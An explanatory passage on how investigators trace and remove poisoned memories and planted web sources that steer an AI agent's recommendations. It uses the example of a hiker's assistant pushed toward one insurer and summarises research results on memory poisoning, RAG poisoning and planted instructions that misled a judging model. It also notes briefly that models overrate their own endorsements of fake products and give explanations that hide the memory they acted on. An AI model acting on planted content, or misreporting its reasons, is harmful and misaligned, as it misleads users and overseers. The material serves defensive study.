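A source can be in the model's context without affecting the answer, and the agent can cite a source that it didn't use. Suppose the insurance answer cites a consumer magazine and the context also included a forum thread, but only the Corvane note changed the choice. The citations would lead the hiker to the magazine rather than the note.

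Wang and colleagues sort the links between a source and an answer into four groups, which call for different kinds of evidence:

| Kind of link | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The agent opened the magazine's page | Usually read it from the log |
| Derivation | The note is a shortened version of the hut guide | Check whether one text reworks the other |
| Support | The policy document backs up the claim about rescue cover | Read both texts and judge |
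| Cause | Without the note, the agent would have chosen another insurer | Usually rerun the agent with something changed |

A poisoned memory can cause an answer even if it contains no evidence for anything the answer says. The policy document can support part of an answer without causing it if the agent opens the document but ignores the exclusion.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to spend money on the ability to rerun a session rather than on more detailed logging, which doesn't reveal causes. They rate an agent's own statements, including its citations, as the weakest evidence. The data-theft study, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), similarly treats alerts from tool-call logs as a way to choose which sessions to examine, not as proof of a cause.

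Even many retrieval logs may not show how much a note contributed to an answer. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves this for agents that always load the same number of memories. Suppose an agent always loads five notes, and the quality of its answer is a baseline plus a contribution from each note. Adding 1 to every note's contribution and subtracting 5 from the baseline doesn't change the predicted quality of any answer, so the logs can't show whether the Corvane note helped or harmed. Running the question with only four notes would resolve this ambiguity.

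### How memory systems score

Wang and colleagues also rated seven memory systems on five abilities. A rating of "exposed" means that the system holds the necessary information but does not use it.

| System | Writing | Retrieval | Conflicting entries | Stale entries | Checking against evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Partial | Partial | No | No | No |
| Reflexion | Partial | Partial | No | No | Partial |
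| MemoryBank | Partial | Full | Exposed | Exposed | No |
| MemGPT | Full | Full | Exposed | Exposed | No |
| LongMem | Partial | Full | No | Partial | No |
| Mem0 | Full | Full | Exposed | Partial | Partial |
| A-MEM | Full | Full | Exposed | Partial | No |

A system can get full marks for writing without tracking where its entries came from, and the survey finds limited support for such tracking overall. Only tools that monitor an agent from outside scored full marks in the last column. Wang and colleagues conclude that this outside tracking doesn't last beyond the session, but NeuroTaint, one of the tools they rated, keeps its labels between sessions. The surveyors assigned the ratings themselves, without an independent second rater, and did not rate MemLineage.

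### Removing one source and asking again

To test whether the note caused the recommendation, the investigator can restore the original input, remove the note and ask the agent again. Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version and the saved search results. If the software searches memory again after the removal, another note may replace the first, and the test then measures the effect of swapping notes instead of removing one.

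One rerun isn't enough, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. Suppose the agent recommends Corvane in 70% of runs with the note and 20% without it. A single pair of runs would show the expected change, from Corvane to another insurer, only 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). In 20 runs with the note and 20 without it, the investigator might see Corvane recommended 14 times and 4 times, respectively. That is a difference of 50 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 27 points, which is enough to show that the note had an effect but not to measure it precisely.

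Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, automate this test for stored memories. They give each memory m a score:

score(m) = h(original answer) − h(answer without m)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The original answer was harmful, so a memory scores 1 if removing it makes the answer harmless and 0 otherwise. MemAudit adds up each memory's scores over all the harmful answers. It combines this total with a second score, which is high for memories that contradict others on similar subjects, and deletes the memories that rank highest.

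One test closely resembles the hiker's problem. Planted memories steer a shopping agent towards one company's product whenever a user wants a toothbrush, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent buys that product. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when 15% of the memories were poisoned.

| Memories deleted | Attacks that still succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3 |
| Random ones | 87.3 |
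| Those retrieved most often | 69.2 |
| Highest removal scores | 48.3 |
| Highest contradiction scores | 47.2 |
| Highest combined scores | 0 |

The removal test alone prevented fewer than half of the attacks that had worked. The zero in the last row is also fragile. It comes from giving the removal score 60% of the weight, which was the best setting on these same tests. At 40% and 80%, about a third of the attacks still succeeded. (For DeepSeek on a second test, the paper gives both 10% and 0% for the same amount of poison.)

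Tan and colleagues measure harm by checking for the attacker's product, which an investigator wouldn't normally know in advance. The hiker already suspects Corvane, so she can count the answers that put it first.

### When planted sources support one another

A removal test can miss every source responsible for a recommendation if any one of them is enough to produce it. In the SearchGEO tests on Gemini 3 Flash, removing one of three agreeing pages would lower the endorsement rate only from 77% to 55%, although all three together account for nearly the whole effect.

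MemAudit failed in the same way. When 24% of the memories in the shopping test were poisoned, 86.7% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded after the cleanup. Tan and colleagues explain that the planted memories reinforced one another, so removing one changed little, and they no longer stood out as contradictory. One hut guide wouldn't fill a quarter of the hiker's memory, but it could easily supply most of her notes on insurance.

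The opposite error occurs when two notes affect the answer only together, like the pair about a trusted comparison site that ranks Corvane first. Removing either note changes the answer, so each appears solely responsible.

Removing sources in groups helps with both problems. But five notes and ten search results can form 32,768 combinations, and at 20 runs each, testing them all would take more than 650,000 runs. So the investigator has to choose sensible groups, such as all the notes, all the pages that mention Corvane, or everything that leads back to one website. The origin records make it possible to group sources by website.

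### Tracing planted texts in a database

Researchers have measured tracing most thoroughly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), using collections of texts that the service provider owns. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which they describe as the first such system. When a user reports a wrong answer, the software retrieves the texts closest to the question, and a language model flags those that led to the error. The software removes the flagged texts and retrieves again, because lower-ranked planted texts can move up. It stops once it has a full set of unflagged texts.

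*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which replaces this judgement with three measurements. Two measure how closely a text matches the question. The third measures how likely a model is to give the wrong answer after reading only that text, which avoids the problem of one planted text masking the effect of another. The software averages the three and splits the candidates into a high-scoring group, which it labels as poisoned, and a low-scoring one.

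The main tests used five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with five planted texts for each question. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless candidates and missed about 1% or less of the planted ones. Each trace took around two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. On one collection, RAGForensics did almost as well against attacks that planted a false answer, but it missed 61–80% of the planted texts in four attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer. Instructions inside those texts had misled the model judging them.

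These results won't carry over directly to the hiker's case. All the errors in the main tests came from successful attacks, and RAGOrigin always labels one group as poisoned, so somebody first has to establish that there was an attack. The test questions also had correct answers, whereas a recommendation is partly a matter of judgement. An honest customer's praise also makes a model more likely to recommend Corvane, so RAGOrigin could flag it alongside the fake consumer test. The provider can search its whole collection again, but the hiker's investigator has only the web results that somebody saved.

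Other methods need only that saved input. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts existing methods for measuring how parts of an input affect the output, and its tests included questions with 50 retrieved texts each. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, so it needs access to the model's internals.

### Answers the model already knew

An answer can also match a page that had no effect on it, because the model learned the same claim in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that nobody can detect this from the answer alone. (By "memory" they mean knowledge from training, not stored notes about a user.)

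One study ran nine open models with and without a passage of text and compared the models' activations. A classifier was then used to distinguish older Wikipedia passages, which the models should have seen in training, from newer ones. Its AUROC was 0.71–0.95, compared with 0.55–0.60 for methods based on how predictable the text was. Comparing only the models' outputs added almost nothing.

The method detects signs that a model has seen a passage before, but Yu and colleagues stress that it doesn't show which source a particular answer relied on. Even the detection is uncertain. The newer passages date from February 2018 onwards, and most of the models came out in 2024, so the models had probably seen many of those passages too. The classifier may be picking up the age of the text rather than whether a model has seen it. It also failed on another benchmark, MIMIR.

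The method also can't distinguish a planted page from a planted note, since both are in the context. A removal test is more useful for the hiker. If the agent still recommends Corvane after every page and note is removed, the recommendation probably comes from training.

### What the user can check herself

Microsoft says most assistants have a settings page where users can see stored memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is under "Personalization" in the chat settings, and users can remove single entries or turn the feature off. The list of saved memories and the citations in an answer cover only part of the minimum record, and neither shows which source determined the answer.

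Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant for its reasons and references, which is easy and sometimes works. If the agent replies that the hiker prefers Corvane, she knows that something is wrong. She can also open any page it cites.

A plausible explanation isn't evidence either way, though, because a model can act on a memory it never mentions, as Wang and colleagues point out. The same model also writes the explanation, with the same false note still in its context. In SearchGEO, models that had endorsed fake products rated their own answers about twice as highly as an outside judge did. A strange explanation can still give her a lead to follow.

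She can get better evidence by running her own rough removal test. She turns memory off, asks the insurance question in several new conversations, then repeats this with memory on. If Corvane comes first only when memory is on, a stored note is the likely cause. Turning memory off removes all her notes at once, so the test can work even if several notes would each produce the recommendation alone. But it also removes her real preferences, and the search results may change between runs, so a small difference would mean little.

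### Deleting the note and everything derived from it

Microsoft suggests periodically clearing an assistant's memory and deleting suspicious entries. Before doing either, the hiker should copy the suspicious note and its date, because deleting the note may destroy the only link back to the hut guide.

Deleting one entry often isn't enough. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists other places where the same information may remain, including raw logs, summaries, embeddings, shared memories and learned procedures. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such leftovers can bring the contamination back after an apparent cleanup. The agent may also have added the false claim to an entry that was originally harmless. *MemoryDojo* identifies the first poisoned entries by comparing copies of the memory from before and after the attack session, then tracks later entries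 separately. An investigator with regular backups could do the same.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated source entries in six memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. Afterwards, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained usable, and at least 92% of the agents' later actions still drew on outdated information. These were ordinary updates rather than attacks, but a poisoned note leaves derived entries behind in the same way.

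Their own method first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material and restores only the entries that pass a check. No affected entry stayed usable, which the design guarantees as long as the system has a complete record of what each entry was derived from. But the agent can lose much of its memory, because after deletions the method restored only 22.4% of the potentially repairable entries in one benchmark and 5.1% in another. The hiker could lose her whole travel profile because one line in it came from Corvane.

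Asking the agent to clean up its own memory works about half the time. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model on 310 cases each. Once a false memory was in place, they asked the agent for a general cleanup without identifying the bad entry. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed or neutralised the false memory and kept all the good ones the test required. Replacing the agent's built-in memory with another memory system changed this rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

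*memorywire* (2026) describes a common format for memory operations and compares ways of removing 30 planted false entries of five kinds. Records of each entry's source helped the most. But when a false instruction was part of a memory that was otherwise legitimate, every automatic method short of wiping the store failed to remove it, because deleting the entry would also have deleted the true part. The tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. The hiker would read "Book huts early; hikers in Norway usually insure with Corvane" and keep only the first half.
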